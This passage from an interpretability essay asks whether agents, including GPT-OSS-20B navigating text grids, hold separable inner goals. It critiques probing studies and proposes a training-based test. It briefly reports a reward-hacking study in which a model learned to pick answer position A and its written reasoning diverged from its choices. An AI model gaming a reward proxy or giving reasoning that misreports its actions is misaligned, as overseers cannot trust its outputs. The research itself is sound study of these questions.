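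The changed weights do seem connected to the tasks. Retraining changed many of the same weights when the reward was the same but the random seed differed, and also when the rewards were for similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. The researcher prefers to describe the agent as having "reflexes", learned reactions that retraining makes stronger or weaker, with a separate set of weights for each, and doesn't read these results as evidence of long-term planning towards a goal. There was no common set of weights that someone could redirect to any goal.

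### What would count for or against an inner goal?

If a network contains a distinct inner goal, as goal realism claims, a probe should be able to follow the coin, and some part of the network should also hold the goal separately from the knowledge and skills the agent uses to reach it.

Suppose a researcher uses one set of levels to find such a part in the key-fetching agent, then edits it. On new levels, the agent now fetches blue keys instead of purple ones. It takes unfamiliar routes, makes detours, and goes back to fetching blue keys after someone moves it elsewhere in the level. Probes for the keys' positions are still accurate. In the unedited agent, the state of this part before the agent moves predicts its choice of key better than the observation alone does. A realist could reasonably count this combination as support for their view, because a false belief about the keys would not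 explain it, although each result on its own has a simpler explanation.

A reductionist could accept all of this and say that the researcher has found a setting on which many learned habits depend, and that "goal" is a convenient name for what the setting does. The maze researcher who expects every motivation to break down into mechanical steps might say something similar and still be happy to call the setting a goal. The two sides would then agree about how the network works and disagree mainly about which description is fundamental.

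The finding could still count against Belrose and Pope's argument that a separable goal slot would be inefficient. Finding such a slot in an agent trained on one unchanging reward would contradict their expectations, whether we called it a goal or knowledge. It would be less surprising in the key-fetching agent, whose reward keeps changing, because a separate record of the valuable colour would save the agent from relearning everything else.

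The results so far don't fit well with the idea that an agent has a single goal slot. Mini and colleagues conclude that their network pursues several goals depending on the context, and its attraction to cheese varies with where the cheese is. The Heist agent follows an order of collection even when that order no longer serves any purpose. In Craftax, different goals seem to depend on different weights. This resembles the collection of context-dependent heuristics that Belrose and Pope describe. A realist could reply that each of these is a small goal with its own mechanism, but that gives up the idea of one mechanism that could pursue any goal placed in it.

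The Sokoban agent is the realist's best case among these agents, because its network represents a plan, acts on it and usually replaces a bad one. But the researchers could not find a representation of how good each plan is. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. It is therefore unclear whether this agent meets the stricter, prediction-based definition from Ngo and colleagues.

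Realism would be harder to defend if every context needed its own edit and no edit carried over to new levels. But a realist could always say that the search missed the right component. Researchers could limit this defence by first testing their search on agents that must store a goal, such as agents that must remember an instruction given at the start of an episode. If they reliably found the stored goal in those agents and repeatedly found nothing similar in agents trained on a single reward, the realist would need a better explanation than a missed component. If they found one in both, the reductionist would have to explain why training produced a component that, according to the efficiency argument, it should not have produced.

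## Can the test be applied to language-model agents?

Researchers could apply the test to language-model agents, but no published work appears to have done so. In the closest study, the prompt specifies which square the model should reach, so a probe that finds the square may have recovered only the instruction and the map printed below it. A proper test would need an agent that learned its target through training.

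### A probe that draws a map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI language model, as it moves through grids written as text. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes. Each square is one token, the unit of text a language model processes, with G for the goal, A for the agent and # for a wall. At every step the model receives the whole grid, writes some reasoning and chooses a direction.

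The probe takes the model's activations h and the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and predicts whether that cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding, which extends smaller grids to 15×15. Running it on every cell produces a map. The activations come from three formatting tokens between the prompt and the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every grid, so any information about the layout in their activations must have come from the earlier text.

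A nonlinear probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly. On 11×11 grids it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Arghal and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the network encodes the grid nonlinearly, but the linear probe would do badly with almost any encoding. It gives each label c the score

$$s_c(x,y) = w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + d_c$$

Along a row, the score for "goal" minus the score for "open" changes by the same amount with every step, so its value at any cell is the average of its values at the two neighbours. If both neighbours score higher as "open", the cell between them must too. The linear probe therefore can't mark a goal that has open cells on both sides, however clearly the activations encode it. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone.

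The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal cell as "goal" in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on the grid size, but it also gave that label to several cells nearby. The researchers had repeated training examples of the rarer labels until all labels were equally common, which penalized a missed goal much more than a false alarm and probably encouraged the extra "goal" labels. When they kept only the most probable cell, it was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids.

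The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% when Arghal and colleagues took the activations after the model's reasoning instead of before it. Another probe, which predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, got the first move right 66.5% of the time after reasoning and 41.5% before. For sequences of five to seven moves, the activations from before the reasoning worked better. They suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the general layout towards the next action. A researcher who probes only immediately before the action could therefore miss a destination that was easier to read earlier.

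#### Do the agent's moves fit the map?

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers attribute these mistakes to an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

They don't compare the 57.9% with chance, which could be high. If the goal is diagonally away from the agent in an open room, two of the four moves are optimal, so some of the agent's mistakes will be optimal by luck on a map with the goal slightly out of place. Scoring the same moves on maps with the goal displaced at random would give a chance level. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map at every grid size. The agent therefore seems to use information that the probe misses, although part of the difference may come from reducing a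 blurred map to a single goal cell.

### Rotated grids and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues prompted the model without training it, so their experiment did not tie the goal to a place as CoinRun's training did. The model might still have already preferred some part of the grid. To check, they reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the agent's starting position with the goal's, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of grids, these changes made no significant difference to the agent's success or accuracy.

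This check could miss a bias. If the agent favours the bottom right and the goals in the original grids are spread evenly, rotating the grids moves some goals into the favoured area and others out of it, so the gains and losses cancel. Comparing accuracy for goals in different parts of the grid would reveal such a bias more reliably. The check also tests only the agent's behaviour. To test the probe, the researchers could have frozen it and measured whether the goal cell it predicted moved with the goal.

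Another set of grids included a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The agent's accuracy was 97.2%, so only about 2% of all its moves were mistakes in the key's direction. Some of these would have happened by chance, since up to half of the possible moves in an open room bring the agent closer to any given cell.

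Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent heads for the key because the model associates keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is that the agent misapplies advice in the prompt, which describes at length how keys open doors and stresses that the agent must pick up the key first. Replacing the key with a meaningless letter, or leaving out the advice, would help separate the two explanations.

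### Copying activations between grids

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the agent uses what the probes read. They built pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 runs, whether they copied at the grid's tokens or at the tokens they had probed. Copying at all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer.

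The success of replacing activations at all layers is weak evidence about how the network represents a goal. Information about the grid reaches later tokens only through the activations at the grid's tokens, so replacing all of those is much like giving the model the other grid as input. Replacing all the activations at the token before the answer is close to copying the answer itself.

The single-layer failures are also hard to interpret. Later tokens can still draw on the original grid through the layers below the edited one, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers. But their results don't show whether the agent uses the map at the probed tokens at all, since it could look at the printed grid again whenever it needs to. Even a successful edit would only have moved the goal in the agent's representation of the grid. It would not have shown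 whether the probe reads a belief or a motive, which was also unresolved in the maze.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, continued this work with the same model and found it much easier to control through its written reasoning than through its activations. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence claiming that its second choice of move was correct. This switched the model's preferred move whenever it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Adding to the activations a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations of one layer over the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

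Their experiments can't separate the goal from its location, because they used one fixed 9×9 layout in which the goal never moved.

### The prompt names the goal

The CoinRun agent receives no text instructions, so any goal it has must come from its trained weights. GPT-OSS-20B is given an instruction to get from A to G. A probe that finds G might be reading the grid's layout, the instruction, or a destination the agent has adopted.

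A simple control would keep the grid but ask the model to reach a different letter, avoid G, or just count the walls. If the probe marked G equally clearly every time, it would be reading the layout. Arghal and colleagues always asked the model to reach G, so their map probe could be detecting just a conspicuous letter.

Even if a probe's reading changes with the instruction, the probe might be reading information the model has just copied from the instruction's text. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model a list of steps to program in order. They identified a set of attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose outputs revealed the next step before the model began writing it. When the model was about to start a step, they made these heads read a different task description instead of the real one. The model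 then carried out the next step from the substituted description about 94% of the time, even when the programming language differed.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly computes what remains to be done by comparing the task description with the code written so far, rather than carrying its current goal forward from token to token. They note that this counts as having a goal on some philosophical accounts but not on those that require one continuously maintained state. For a probe, this means that the activations can contain a goal the agent acts on even though that goal is stored in the prompt.

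#### What should the baseline read?

The equivalent of a probe on the screen image is a probe on the input text, or on its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. Arghal and colleagues report neither probe in the main text or the appendices. The earliest layer they probed was layer 7. They compare their plan probes with random guessing and with probes of other sizes.

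The size comparison addresses a different worry, that the probe is solving the maze itself. If it were, they argue, a larger probe should do better, but the four-layer probe did not consistently beat the two-layer one. With 3,000 training runs, though, the larger probe may have overfitted. Neither comparison shows how many moves a probe could predict from the grid alone.

The baseline probe has to use the embeddings of the grid's own tokens. The three formatting tokens have the same embeddings for every grid, so a probe on them would be certain to fail, which would make the activations look more informative by comparison.

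A text baseline is not very informative for the map, because the text already contains the correct label for every cell. It is more informative for labels that require computation, such as the agent's next moves or the length of the shortest path. Arghal and colleagues' best probe for path length was off by 2.67 steps on average. In an empty room, the path length is exactly the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances between A and G, so it would be useful to know how well that sum predicts path length on the other grids.

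Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Represented but Not Used*. They trained linear probes to rank an agent's four possible moves on a 5×5 grid by the remaining distance to the goal, given the walls seen so far. The probes still ranked the moves correctly when a wall forced a detour and the sum of horizontal and vertical distances gave the wrong ranking. This is better evidence of computation inside the network, although a fixed formula is a weaker baseline than a probe trained on the text.

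Luo and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse move in 37.5% of states where the probe identified the best one. The opposite happened in only 0.1%. They trained their probe on correct answers, so it reads which move would serve the stated goal rather than which move the agent will make.

An embedding baseline can overturn a conclusion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) re-examined experiments in which language models seemed to predict labels derived from their own activations. Probes on the input embeddings closely tracked the models' performance, so the models could have done the task without special access to their inner layers. Cruder cues are also worth checking. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

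### Teaching the target through training

The closest language-model equivalent of the coin experiment uses multiple-choice questions. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, which made the first position a proxy for the target, the correct answer. The researchers then shuffled the options. One model with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right. After training on shuffled options, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Some larger models kept solving the problems despite the same biased training.

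These results include several of the comparison agents that a probe study needs. Some models choose an option by its position and others choose the correct answer, and their choices on shuffled questions show which. A probe could easily mislead when applied to one model with 3 billion parameters. Another language model, acting as judge, found that on about 66% of test questions this model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model picked a wrong option, usually A. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the figure at 19%. A probe might read the correct answer from such a model even though its choices follow the position.

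Mishra and colleagues did not probe activations, and their biased training set would not suit a position probe, for the same reason that a maze whose corner never moves would not. The mazes in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) have the same problem because the start and goal are always at opposite corners.

In a text grid, the target and the proxy could move around together. The following design is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tried it:

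1. Mark the target with a neutral letter, such as Q, and scatter other letters around the grid. The prompt lists the possible moves and does not say what to reach.
2. Give every grid one alcove, a cell with walls on three sides, in a random place. Train the model with a reward for reaching Q, and always put Q in the alcove.
3. Fit and freeze a probe as for the coin, using activations from just before the model's reply.
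4. Score it on grids with Q elsewhere and the alcove empty.

The model should answer without written reasoning, at least at first. Otherwise it might write "I need to reach Q", and a probe on later tokens could read the goal from that sentence. If the researcher allows reasoning, she needs another baseline that predicts the goal from the reasoning text.

She should train several comparison agents, some with Q placed anywhere and some with a reward for reaching the alcove while Q is elsewhere. Using different letters in different runs would reduce the influence of associations from the model's earlier training. She also needs to check that the model did not prefer Q or the alcove before the new training.

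One baseline would be a probe on the grid's text. The other would be the same kind of probe on the model from before the new training, run on the same grids. This earlier model is a more useful comparison than a network with random weights, because a pretrained language model may already encode letters and walls well enough for a probe to find them.

The researcher can still use the prompt to check the method. They could instruct the original model to go to Q in one run and to the alcove in another, on the same grid, and confirm from its moves that it obeys. A probe trained to predict the instructed destination should then change its reading with the instruction. If it didn't, the chosen layer or tokens might be the wrong place to look for a destination, and failing to find one in the trained agents would be weak evidence that they don't represent one.
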